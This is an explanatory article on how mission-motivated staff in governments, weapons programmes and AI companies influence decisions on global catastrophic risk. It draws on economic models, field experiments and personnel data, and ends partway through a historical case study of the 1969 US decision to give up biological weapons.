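# How mission-motivated staff in influential institutions affect decisions on global catastrophic risk

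## What it means to reduce catastrophic risk from inside an institution

Working from inside means taking a job at a powerful institution to improve its decisions. People who want to lower the chance of a global catastrophe have tried this in governments, weapons laboratories, public health agencies and, more recently, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). They have advised presidents, written pandemic plans, made nuclear weapons less likely to go off by accident, and tested AI models for dangerous abilities. It is hard to tell how well the strategy works, partly because these people also do the institution's ordinary work, which may add to the danger, and partly because nobody can observe what someone else would have done in the same job.

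### The risks and the people

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would kill or gravely harm people on a worldwide scale, though there is no agreed threshold. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) refers loosely to death and destruction on a global scale, and Baum's (2009) review gives the book's rough cut-off as 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. In 2022, Congress adopted its own definition, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Title 6—Domestic Security* and covers events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid impacts and emerging technologies.

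Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The American statute covers only extinction. The wider sense comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) also counts a civilisation that collapses and never recovers. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what the idea includes, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it not completely clear what the notion amounts to. The choice of definition probably makes little difference to the daily work of a weapons engineer or a pandemic planner.

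Bostrom expects the great bulk of existential risk to come from human activity. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred years, but it has no such record with its own inventions. If he is right, most of the risk depends on decisions people make, usually as part of their jobs.

Mission-motivated staff are people who take or keep a job largely because they want a particular public outcome, here a lower risk of catastrophe. How much they achieve depends partly on mission match, the agreement between what staff want to achieve and what their organisation's leaders want. A career environmental official under a president who wants weaker environmental rules has a poor match. In *What Motivates Bureaucrats*, Golden (2000) studied career civil servants during the Reagan years, when many had a poor match.

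### Why a few offices hold so many of the decisions

The US president alone can order the use of American nuclear weapons. Neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some analysts estimate that in a missile attack the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and decide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* reports polling in which 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with one person having this power.

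Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable AI models, are also few, partly because computing power is expensive. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use, equivalent to 1.7 million and 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips respectively, according to the median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A frontier company's decision to delay a model or skip a test can affect a large part of the industry's most advanced work.

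Responsibility for pandemics or asteroids is more scattered. The 2022 law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to assess global catastrophic risk with officials from a list of seventeen entries, including the president's national security adviser, the head of NASA and the Secretary of Transportation. That is still a small number of offices for risks to the whole planet, which explains why a job in one of them is appealing.

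### From a job offer to a safer decision

To reduce catastrophic risk from inside an institution, a person must first be hired, by recruiters who may prefer candidates without strong views about the institution's work. They must then keep the aim that brought them there, perhaps for a decade, and hold a useful position when a relevant decision comes up. Position here means a person's formal powers and their access to information and decision-makers, which they can lose suddenly in a reorganisation or an election.

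Next, the person has to change the decision. The safer option might have won without them, so their effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened with someone else in the post. Last, the benefit of that change has to outweigh the harm the person does through the ordinary work of the job. That harm begins in the first week, even if the person never faces an important decision.

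### Six ways to influence a decision

Formal authority is the right to decide, such as a head teacher's right to close the school because of snow. Few mission-motivated staff have it for the decisions that matter most. But *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes it from real authority, which is effective control over what happens, and shows how a subordinate can have real authority without any formal authority.

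In their model, a boss and a subordinate each put effort into learning which of several projects are good. The boss finds out with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks the project she likes best. An uninformed boss accepts the subordinate's proposal, because she might choose something worse on her own. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose, for illustration, that the boss is informed on one decision in five and the subordinate on nine in ten. The subordinate then determines 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the decisions, although he has no formal authority over any of them. His share rises when the boss is overloaded or decisions are urgent.

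In Aghion and Tirole's model, when the aide's favourite project goes ahead, the boss receives on average only a fraction α of what her own favourite would have earned her. Much like mission match, α measures how closely their interests agree. Aghion and Tirole expect a boss to defer to a better-informed aide only if their aims are not too far apart. So the mission-motivated employees whom leaders trust most easily may be those who want roughly what the leaders already want, and who therefore change decisions least.

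Control of information is the most common source of this kind of power. A mechanic who tells a driver that the brakes will last another year has more or less decided whether they get replaced. James Thomson worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), he recalls that the American ambassador in Saigon refused to sign off on cables that were candid about the South Vietnamese government's weaknesses.

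Staff also choose which options to present to decision-makers and which to leave out. In a nuclear crisis, the president would reportedly choose from a book of prepared war plans and could ask for an alternative only if time allowed. The officers who wrote the book therefore have a good deal of influence over a decision that is legally the president's alone.

The staff who have to carry out a decision may refuse, but more often they question it, like a pharmacist who calls the doctor before filling an unusual prescription. Similarly, the Congressional Research Service expects that if military officers doubted a nuclear order was lawful, consultations and a changed order would be more likely than a refusal.

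Hiring affects an institution's decisions more slowly, by changing who will make or inform them later. Thomson describes the reverse, a loss of expertise at the State Department. The McCarthy-era purges stripped its Far East bureau of its best China experts, and the Kennedy administration made virtually no effort to bring them back. Later, as Vietnam became more critical, "can-do guys" replaced the specialists, who were generally pessimistic.

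Finally, staff can threaten to leave. When the Reagan administration planned lie-detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information, Secretary of State George Shultz said to reporters that he would leave the day the government told him it did not trust him. The White House quickly backed down, according to a Brown University text on the ethics of public office. A junior analyst who made the same threat might simply leave sooner, because an analyst is easier to replace than a secretary of state.

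### How the institution pushes back

An institution's incentives, such as promotion and pay, influence the staff who are trying to change it. Thomson describes a typical State Department desk officer who inherits a policy towards some country, keeps it intact for two to four years and hands it to a successor. The system generally rewards this with promotion. Pay that makes leaving or dissenting costly is known as golden handcuffs, and it usually consists of company shares that vest over time (become the employee's property in stages). An employee who would give up a month's salary to make a point may hesitate to give up shares worth as much as a house.

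Loyalty is harder to resist because it is pleasant. Thomson admits that he enjoyed it when his superior called him "my favorite dove". George Ball, the Undersecretary of State, had serious doubts about the war, and colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate. Everybody felt better after he spoke, which he did from time to time at their request, but the escalation continued. Thomson calls this the domestication of dissenters. He also describes an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials stay silent on today's issue so that people will listen to them on a later one. Thomson was writing as a participant who had left, and he concedes that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet.

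The best-known statement of the problem is Miles's law, "where you stand depends on where you sit". Fay (2016), in *Bureaucratic Rigidity, Miles' Law, and Military Innovation*, explains it as meaning that a person's post in a bureaucracy determines their position on an issue. Rufus Miles supervised budget examiners in the US Bureau of the Budget in the late 1940s. One of them, a harsh critic of a certain agency, rather reluctantly took a higher-grade job there. Miles predicted that within three or four months the man would be defending the agency and criticising the Bureau. He was right, though it took about two months longer than he predicted. Miles thought no worse of the man, since speaking up for the agency was now his job.

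That last point complicates the idea of value drift, a change in a person's aims or beliefs caused by their surroundings rather than by reasons they would endorse. The examiner may have drifted. He may also have learned things about the agency that he could not see from the Bureau, or have done what his new employer paid him to do. The same explanations could apply to someone who joins an AI company worried and is less worried three years later, and that person may not know which are true.

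### Leaving and objecting

The usual terms for this situation come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 used "exit" to mean leaving a failing organisation and "voice" to mean objecting from within. *Taking Voice Seriously* recounts his example of a dangerous car, whose buyers can switch to another maker or band together and press the management to build safer ones. Loyalty is the trait that keeps some people in the organisation when they could leave. The responses are not mutually exclusive, as War on the Rocks' *Let’s Give Mattis a Break* points out in discussing people who joined the first Trump administration despite serious differences with its policies.

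Officials can resign without publicly explaining why. Anthony Lake and three other aides did so when they left the staff of Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, according to The Intercept's *Should Officials Resign When the Government Goes Crazy* (2017). A Los Angeles Times article (1993) describes an etiquette in which departing officials exchange friendly letters, do not mention dissent, and remain able to return to government later. It also treats staying on in the hope of softening a bad policy as an honourable choice. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) counts more than a hundred federal officials who instead resigned on principle under President Trump.

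Leaving also affects those who stay. Brito Vieira describes Hirschman's worry that exit removes the most resourceful and articulate members, so the remaining objectors have fewer people to speak for them. An official who stays for this reason, or because the next person might have fewer scruples, is arguing from replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work in their place.

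### A rough formula

The chain can be written as a sum:

*Net effect = (chance of still holding the aim and the post) × (chance of having a say) × (shift in the probability of the safer decision, relative to a likely replacement) − (harm done by the work)*

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a staff member has a 30% chance of still being in the job with the same aim when a decision comes up, and in that case a 20% chance of having a say in it. With a say, they would make the safer choice 5 percentage points more likely than their probable replacement would. Overall, compared with that replacement, they raise the chance of the safer choice by 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. About 330 such people would change one decision on average, if their efforts did not overlap.

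The harm has to be measured in the same unit as the benefit, as an equivalent loss in the probability of the safer decision. If the harm is 0.001, the job is worth taking, with a net gain of 0.002. A harm of 0.003 cancels the benefit, and a harm of 0.005 means the person has made matters worse by 0.002, even if they behaved admirably when the decision was made.

Staff who doubt an institution's policy can do harm by shielding it from criticism. In Thomson's White House, doubters often handled public relations because their own doubts made them good at soothing other people's. One colleague, whom Thomson calls brilliant and humane, spent three quarters of his working days drafting replies to important critics, writing conciliatory language for speeches and receiving delegations of outraged Quakers. This work kept critics away from the people making policy. At a frontier AI company, the main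 worry is that staff concerned about risk will help speed up the development of powerful AI, leaving less time to make it safe. The dispute over whether worried people should take such jobs at all centers on this concern.

Replaceability affects both the harm and the benefit of taking a job, though it is easy to consider only one. Taking the job adds little harm if an equally able person would have done the same work, and little benefit if that person would also have argued for the safer option.

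The estimate is also very uncertain. If each of the three factors could be three times too high or too low, the product could range from about 0.0001 to 0.08. Supporters of working from inside can reply that even tiny gains are worth having when the stakes are this large. Bostrom calculates that if 10 million billion future lives are possible, cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. But larger stakes also multiply any harm, so it matters more whether the work raises or lowers risk, and the size of the stakes is not evidence either way.

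### Keeping the wrong people out

A complementary proposal is to keep malevolent people away from power. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann are concerned with leaders who have strongly elevated levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism, such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They want research into tests for these traits that a clever candidate cannot fake, and norms for screening prospective heads of government and chief executives with them, somewhat like security clearances. They also see value in reforms that reduce political instability and polarisation.

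They acknowledge that governments could use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths, that some results would be wrong, and that the tests would count against people for traits they cannot change. They also call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to several of the broader long-term dangers fairly weak. 80,000 Hours, a career advice group, lists the problem as "sometimes recommended" in its short profile *Risks from malevolent actors* and notes that very little work exists on it. Screening also needs an institution to adopt it, while a single person can try to work from inside one by applying for a job.

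Althaus and Baumann also acknowledge that their evidence may be biased, because journalists and historians could notice malevolent traits more readily in leaders who did great harm than in leaders who did good. Anyone who collects stories about insiders and catastrophic risk has a similar problem.

### Which cases, and what is missing from the record

The cases that follow come from nuclear and biological weapons, pandemic planning, government AI policy and AI companies. They were chosen to vary in the position people held, the opposition they met and the outcome. They are not a representative sample of everyone who has tried, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people succeed.

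Successes are almost certainly over-represented among known cases. Historians tend to start from a notable decision and work back to the people near it, who write memoirs, give interviews and have some reason to remember their own part as large. Historians will find little about someone who took a government job, waited ten years and never got close to a decision, or about an official who resigned with a friendly letter.

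The distortion could be large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people try and 5 succeed. If 4 of the successes and only 6 of the 95 failures become public, then 4 in 10 known attempts succeeded, while the true rate is 1 in 20. Secrecy also hides some successes, especially prevented accidents, and a spectacular failure can attract more attention than a quiet success, so nobody knows how large the bias is. Field experiments largely avoid it because researchers choose the participants before anyone knows the result.

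## What experiments and personnel records show about motivated staff

Economists mostly study motivated staff in groups of thousands who do similar work, such as health workers who visit families or officials who buy things for the government. Few, if any, of these workers took their jobs to prevent a global catastrophe. Their records can still show whether people who believe in an organisation's mission work differently from colleagues who do not, and whether a job changes what people believe.

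### What a worker who cares is worth

The usual starting point is a model in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005). An employer needs a worker to carry out a project, which either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort e, which is also the probability of success. Effort is unpleasant for the worker by an amount e²/2, so each extra unit is more unpleasant than the last. The employer cannot observe effort, but she can promise a bonus b if the project succeeds. The worker also gets a private value t from success, as a teacher does when a pupil learns to read.

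Apart from a fixed wage, the worker expects to gain e × (b + t) − e²/2. A little more effort is worthwhile as long as its benefit, b + t, exceeds its cost, e. The worker therefore stops at

*e = b + t*

The employer values success at p and keeps p − b of it after paying the bonus. Before the fixed wage, she expects to gain (p − b) × (b + t). A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves her with less of it. Her best choice is

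*b = (p − t)/2*

If the worker values success at least as much as she does, she pays no bonus at all.

Suppose success is worth 0.6 to the employer. A worker who cares only about money (t = 0) gets a bonus of 0.3 and succeeds 30% of the time. A worker with t = 0.2 gets a bonus of 0.2 and succeeds 40% of the time. The employer pays a third less for each success and gets more of them, so her expected gain rises from 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

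Besley and Ghatak require p + t, which is at most 0.8 here, to stay below 1 because effort is a probability. The fixed wage must be below 0.6²/4 = 0.09, or the employer would lose money on the unmotivated worker. The workers must also lack good alternatives. With a fixed wage of zero, the contracts above are worth 0.045 to the unmotivated worker and 0.08 to the motivated one, and either would leave for something better.

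If a rival offers both workers a job worth 0.125 to them, the employer can keep them only by raising the bonuses to 0.3 for the motivated worker and 0.5 for the other. Both then succeed half the time. The motivated worker is still cheaper but no longer works harder. Frontier AI companies compete for the same researchers, so they may be closer to this case than to the one without a rival.

Motivation in this model depends on the employer as well as the worker. The same person has a high t when working for an employer who shares their mission, a lower t with one whose mission differs, and a t of zero with one who only wants profit. A doctor who is devoted to a free clinic might be only ordinarily motivated at a cosmetic surgery practice. Employers therefore benefit from mission match, because staff who agree with their leaders work harder for less money.

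### How agreement makes change harder

With the best bonus, the employer's expected gain is (p + t)²/4, so she has to consider her staff's enthusiasm (t) as well as her own benefit (p). Suppose a reform would raise p from 0.6 to 0.7, but the motivated worker dislikes it and t would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. The employer's expected gain would fall from 0.16 to about 0.14, so she is better off without the reform. With the unmotivated worker, her gain would rise from 0.09 to about 0.12, so she would go ahead.

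Besley and Ghatak give this as a reason public bureaucracies have a reputation for resisting innovation. Whether the resistance is good depends on the reform. It can come from weapons designers who love their work when a government tries to close a weapons programme, or from inspectors who care about safety when it tries to drop an inspection, and in both cases it makes the change harder.

Staff can also influence the mission itself. In an extension of Besley and Ghatak's model, the employer and the worker each have an ideal mission on a scale from 0 to 1, which for a school could run from secular to strongly religious. In their example, the employer's ideal is 0.2 and the teacher's is 0.6. If the employer can commit to a mission in the contract, her best choice is 0.4. She moves halfway to get more effort from the teacher, who doesn't have to argue for the change.

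But if the employer chooses the mission after hiring, she picks 0.2. Motivated recruits therefore have good reason to ask whether an organisation can change its mission once they have joined. Besley and Ghatak mention a board of trustees as one safeguard. Their model also has only one worker, and a large organisation would be unlikely to move its mission halfway to please one recruit in a thousand.

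### When the president changes and the staff do not

When a new US president takes office, the federal government's mission changes, but most of its employees keep their jobs. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) used these transitions to measure what happens when staff and leaders disagree. They linked federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations to identify the party affiliation of almost two million employees.

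About 80% of political appointees, who hold the top positions, were Democrats under Presidents Clinton and Obama, compared with about 30% under Presidents Bush and Trump. But appointees hold only 0.24% of positions, and the share of Democrats among career civil servants hardly changed from one president to the next.

Spenkuch and colleagues measured the performance of procurement officers, who buy services and construction work for the government and supervise the contracts. Their data covered 1.08 million contracts from 2004 to 2019, handled by 15,187 officers. The measure was each contract's cost overrun, which is the final cost minus the initial cost, as a share of the initial cost. They compared the same officer's contracts under a president of the officer's own party and under a president of another party. This removes the effect of any permanent differences between officers, such as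 how careful they are.

The average overrun was 18.6% of the initial cost. Misalignment, where an officer serves under the other party's president, added about 1.1 percentage points, or roughly 6% of the average overrun. In their 2021 working paper, Spenkuch and colleagues had put that share at 8%. The effect was larger for contracts of at least $25,000, at 1.8 percentage points, so misalignment would add about $1,800 to a $100,000 contract. For smaller contracts, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Longer contracts also ran later under misaligned officers.

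The pattern was similar when Obama replaced Bush and when Trump replaced Obama, so it is unlikely that one unusual president explains it. Misaligned officers did not get harder contracts or heavier workloads, and the link between their performance and promotion did not change. Spenkuch and colleagues think morale is the most likely explanation. In a government survey with 5.6 million responses, employees who were probably Democrats said they put in more effort, and identified more with their agency's mission, under Democratic presidents. This evidence is weaker than the contract data because the survey is anonymous and does not record party, so Spenkuch and colleagues had to estimate it from each person's sex, minority status and department.

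Party affiliation is also a crude measure of mission motivation. A Democrat who buys cleaning services for the Department of Agriculture may care about the work about as much under any president. The contracts also exclude the Defense Department, which operates the country's nuclear forces. And the effect is modest. Officers who disagreed with the president about a great deal still did most of their job about as well as before.

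Spenkuch and colleagues found no meaningful rise in overall departures of civil servants around changes of president, although departures of senior career executives were higher than usual in Obama's last months. They quote a US diplomat who resigned over the decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement but urged colleagues to stay and "make things a little bit better, a little bit at a time".

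These records suggest a tradeoff for people who want to work from inside a government. Political appointees are closer to decisions, but presidents mostly choose people from their own side. Civil servants can stay through several presidents, but will probably spend years working for leaders they disagree with and may lose some of their motivation.

### Reminding health workers what the job is for

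Khan (2023), in *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance*, tested whether an organisation can increase the motivation of people it already employs, which voter records cannot show. The study involved 710 community health workers in the Haripur district of Pakistan, all women, who had been in the job for 15 years on average. Each was supposed to visit about 156 households a month to give advice, check on pregnant women and examine children. Nobody monitored the visits closely, and Khan reports that no workers were fired.

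Khan randomly assigned the workers to five groups. The first attended three monthly sessions, where they watched a video of the district health officer explaining the programme's mission, discussed what it meant to them, and then had some refresher training. The second, a placebo group, got only the refresher training. The third could earn 25 rupees for each extra household they visited, up to 500 rupees a month (2.9% of their salary). The fourth got both the mission sessions and the bonus, and the fifth, a control group, got neither. Every month, surveyors asked ten randomly chosen households in each worker's area whether she had visited.

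| Group | Rise in the chance of a household visit | Change in an index of other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mission sessions | 5.7 percentage points | 0.125 standard deviations |
| Bonus | 9.7 percentage points | 0.046, not statistically significant |
| Both | 7.1 percentage points | 0.135 standard deviations |
| Refresher training only | 1.3 percentage points, not statistically significant | 0.050, not statistically significant |

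In the control group, 35.3% of households got a visit in a given month. The bonus raised that figure more than the mission sessions did, but it had little effect on anything else. Workers who attended the mission sessions also did more antenatal checks and screened more households for tuberculosis, neither of which earned a bonus, and they walked further to reach families on the edge of the community. Workers given both the sessions and the bonus made fewer visits than those given only the bonus, probably because they gave up some bonus pay to do the rest of the job properly.

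Khan's 2025 journal article also reports better performance on visits and other tasks, and better health among the children in these communities. The improvement on unpaid tasks is perhaps the most encouraging result for people who want motivated staff in safety jobs, because much safety work consists of unrewarded checks that are hard to measure. A bonus for finishing a project on time would tend to draw staff's attention away from these checks.

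The experiment has clear limits. The bonus was tiny, so the results don't show how a mission compares with a large financial incentive. The sessions ran for three months in one district, and their message was that mothers and children should have basic health care, which probably no health worker disagreed with.

Another Pakistani study, the 2015 working paper *Personalities and public sector performance*, measured something a little closer to integrity. It found that doctors in Punjab who scored higher on tests of personality and public service motivation came to work more often and falsified inspection reports less. But nobody can assign personalities at random, so something else about these doctors may explain their behaviour.

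### Whether good careers attract the wrong people

An institution that offers pay and promotion might attract people who are motivated by them. Zambia's government worried about this in 2010, when it created a civil service job for health workers in remote villages. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues turned the recruitment drive into an experiment covering 48 districts, reported in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020).

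In half of the districts, the posters advertised a career, with a chance to become a nurse or clinical officer, while in the other half they advertised a chance to serve the community. Everything else about the job was the same, and all the recruits learned about the same career opportunities during a year of training. Any later difference in their work should therefore reflect who had applied, not what the job offered them.

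The career posters attracted applicants who were, on average, more talented and less prosocial, meaning less concerned with helping others. But the most talented applicants they attracted were as prosocial as the most talented of the other applicants. The selection panels weighted talent heavily, so the people they hired through the career posters were more talented than the other recruits and just as prosocial.

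Ashraf and colleagues attribute this to the applicants' other job options. Very able people can usually earn more elsewhere, so those who apply for a modest job in a village clinic probably want to help. Less able people have fewer options, so a promise of promotion may be enough to attract them even if they care little about the patients.

Changing the recruitment poster had large effects. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits and organised twice as many community meetings. In their areas, 30% more women gave birth at a health centre, and the share of children under five who were underweight fell by 25%.

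Career incentives can still drive out people who care. The result depended on the panels choosing the top applicants. If they had picked at random, they might well have hired less prosocial people. Ashraf and colleagues also cite an experiment by Deserranno (2019) in which expecting higher earnings discouraged prosocial candidates from applying for a job promoting health and selling products for a non-governmental organisation.

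The explanation also fits some institutions much better than others. Taking a government safety job at half of an industry salary is some evidence that an excellent engineer cares about safety, but joining the highest-paying AI company is not, because the money alone would be a good enough reason. Such a company may still employ many people who care, but it cannot identify them by their willingness to accept the job. The Zambian experiment also provides little evidence about golden handcuffs, since it changed what people knew when they applied, not what they would lose by leaving.

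### Whether the job changes the person

Khan's experiment suggests that employers can also change the motivation people bring to work. After the sessions, workers were more likely to say that the organisation's mission agreed with their own thinking. That is welcome in a programme for mothers and children, but a weapons laboratory could use the same method. If it showed staff a video of the director and held a friendly discussion afterwards, some of them might come to feel that they had always shared the laboratory's aims.

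Arguing for a position can also change what people believe. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) ran field experiments at international debating competitions, where organisers assign debaters a side at random. Debaters came to hold factual beliefs that favoured the side they had to defend, and became more confident that their side was the stronger one. Because sides were assigned at random, debaters could not choose a side they already agreed with, as people can when they choose an employer.

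The effect was smaller than in laboratory experiments, but it persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times higher. If the effect arose only because debaters lacked arguments for the other side, hearing those arguments should have reduced it. This looks like value drift, at least on a small scale, since the debaters' sides were drawn at random and the draw gave them no reason to believe the side they got.

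A debate is over in an afternoon and the debaters' livelihoods don't depend on it, so the experiments cannot show whether years of defending an employer would have a larger effect, or whether people would learn to keep their work and their opinions separate, as barristers are supposed to. Thomson's White House colleague who soothed critics of the Vietnam War was doing something similar to the debaters for much longer. People in press offices and policy teams are probably at greater risk of self-persuasion than people who test equipment.

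Co-workers could also influence motivation. *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, a preliminary draft by Besley and Ghatak (2016), models how motivation spreads or disappears through contact at work. In the model, motivated workers enjoy making an effort, while selfish workers make an effort only for a bonus. Employers cannot tell them apart, so each offers everyone the same contract, with or without a bonus. Motivated workers dislike bonuses because they would rather have their employer's trust.

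When a motivated and a selfish worker share a workplace, one may adopt the other's outlook. The type that is happier under the current contracts is more likely to win the other over. If μ is the share of motivated workers, it changes in each period by

*σ × μ × (1 − μ) × (2ρ − 1)*

Here σ measures how much the two types mix, and ρ is the probability that the motivated outlook wins in a mixed pair. Suppose 30% of workers are motivated, σ is 0.5 and ρ is 0.4. The share of motivated workers changes by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.021, so it falls to about 28%. If ρ were 0.6, it would rise to about 32%.

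The probability ρ depends on how many workers are motivated. When motivated workers are common, more employers can do without bonuses, which makes those workers happier and their outlook more attractive. When they are rare, most employers pay bonuses, and the motivated workers are the unhappy ones. Everyone eventually becomes motivated if the share of motivated workers starts above a tipping point, and nobody stays motivated if it starts below.

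If something similar happens inside organisations, ten worried people who join the same team might keep their aims for longer than ten who join separate teams. This is speculative, because Besley and Ghatak describe a whole economy rather than a single office and have no data on actual workers. Their selfish and motivated types also differ in whether they enjoy making an effort, whereas two equally hard-working engineers can disagree completely about whether a product is safe.

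The little direct evidence on how co-workers influence each other comes from Khan, who gave some health workers the mission sessions alone with a facilitator and others in groups of 20 to 30. Performance improved equally in both formats. But these women work alone in separate communities, so colleagues had little opportunity to influence each other between sessions.

### Working harder and deciding differently

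In all of these studies, the better worker is the one who does more of what the leaders asked for. The health officer in Haripur wanted more home visits, the Zambian government wanted healthier children, and the White House presumably wanted its contracts finished on budget.

Extra effort from motivated staff reduces catastrophic risk when their ordinary work does. A motivated pandemic planner who checks the vaccine stockpile more carefully makes people safer without changing anyone's mind. But in the first example from Besley and Ghatak's model, the matched worker raises the chance of success from 30% to 40% whatever the project is. If the project is a more dangerous weapon, or an AI model that nobody knows how to control, the extra effort adds to the harm. The employer also pays less for this effort, because people who believe in the mission accept lower wages.

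To change a decision, staff may have to do things that would count as poor performance in these studies. If a procurement officer held up a contract because she thought it was dangerous, the federal data would show a delay. A health worker who spent the month telling the district officer that his programme was a mistake would have made fewer visits. Researchers could in principle record such objections and check later who was right, but these studies mainly measured visits, costs, delays and health.

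Major decisions about catastrophic risk are also rare, which makes an adviser's effect hard to detect. If having a motivated adviser raised the probability of the safer choice from 50% to 55%, a researcher would need about 1,560 independent decisions with such an adviser and as many without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Spenkuch and colleagues had data on more than a million contracts, but American presidents have decided whether to abandon an entire class of weapons only a handful of times, and no researcher randomly assigned their advisers.

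## Advisers and the end of the US biological weapons programme in 1969

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which use living organisms such as anthrax bacteria to spread disease. It would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that organisms produce. Nixon asked for nothing in return. Some White House advisers had wanted this outcome for years.

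### A review that the Pentagon asked for

The process began on 30 April 1969, when Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended an immediate review of chemical and biological weapons to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Laird expected criticism of these programmes to grow, according to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), a collection of declassified documents. The review would go through the National Security Council (NSC), the committee of senior officials that advises the president on foreign and military policy. Kissinger ran its staff.

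Kissinger told Nixon that American policy was uncertain and public concern was increasing, according to an editorial note to the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (NSSM 59). The memorandum, issued on 28 May, ordered a study of chemical and biological weapons. It assigned work to the State and Defense Departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the president's science adviser. The Defense Department was so slow with its part that Kissinger had to extend the deadline to October.

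Michael Guhin, a junior member of the NSC staff, handled the subject. In *The Nixon NSC* (2019), the transcript of a 1998 discussion among former staff, Guhin recalls his colleague Morton Halperin telling him that he got it because nobody else wanted it and he was young enough. Guhin drafted the paper that set out the issues for Nixon to decide. Before the main preparatory meeting, he also sent Kissinger an outline of the position each agency would probably take, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian, in *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*.

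Guhin had no formal authority over any weapon, but his superiors were busy with Vietnam and nuclear arms talks, which gave him the kind of real authority that Aghion and Tirole describe. Richard Moose, who was stirring up opposition to the weapons from Congress, came to believe that Guhin and the interagency staff had the leverage. He recalled that the Pentagon was divided and that the State Department "just couldn't get its act together". Moose said this with Guhin in the room, so he may have overstated Guhin's influence. It is unclear whether Guhin counts as mission-motivated, since he was assigned the subject and may have had no strong view on germ weapons when he started.

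### A biologist with a selfish argument

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist well known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself, had a strong view. He became a consultant to the US arms control agency in the summer of 1963. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he describes visiting Fort Detrick, the army's biological research centre in Maryland, where a colonel showed him a building for making anthrax spores and said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

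Meselson concluded that the best reason for the United States not to make biological weapons was that they were cheap. The United States could afford hydrogen bombs and most countries could not, so it had no interest in showing the world a cheap way to kill the population of a city. A general or a national security adviser could accept this argument without becoming less hawkish.

Meselson encouraged more than 5,000 scientists to sign a petition against biological warfare, according to the Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012). He also befriended senators' young assistants, who were always looking for ideas for their bosses. He knew Kissinger from Harvard, and soon after Nixon's election the two met by chance at Boston airport. Kissinger asked what he should do about Meselson's "thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

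The index of letters in the Meselson Archive's *1969* lists Meselson's January 1969 reply to the president-elect's office, declining a position in the new administration. He remained a professor who had held high security clearances and could get his papers to Kissinger, but he had no vote in any meeting.

On 25 July 1969, Meselson and the chemist Paul Doty chaired a one-day discussion in Massachusetts among 29 scientists, lawyers and arms control experts. Guhin attended. The Salk Institute co-sponsored the meeting, and its president sent Kissinger the main arguments in a letter (Slater, 1969). The group thought that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, but that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable. It was also very interested in a proposal from James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, for the United States to ban its own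 biological weapons without waiting for other countries. Kissinger sent a routine reply saying that he would consider the group's suggestions. Four months later, Nixon did almost exactly what Wiggins had proposed, although he kept defensive research, which Wiggins would have banned too.

The government's own scientific advisers reached a similar conclusion. In October, Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, reminded Kissinger that the President's Science Advisory Committee had recommended giving up all offensive biological weapons and destroying the stocks. DuBridge agreed and, Wampler reports, wanted any such decision to be widely publicised because he thought earlier inconsistency had left the public cynical about government policy.

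### Ninety minutes in the Situation Room

On 30 October 1969, Kissinger chaired a meeting of officials to prepare the question for the president. The minutes, the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), list three choices on biological weapons. The United States could keep a full capability, including lethal agents; only incapacitants, germs meant to make people ill without killing them; or only research and development, either for defence alone or for attack as well.

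Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, who wanted the full capability. The State Department's representatives expected their department to oppose it, and one of them, Ronald Spiers, saw a consensus for keeping only the research.

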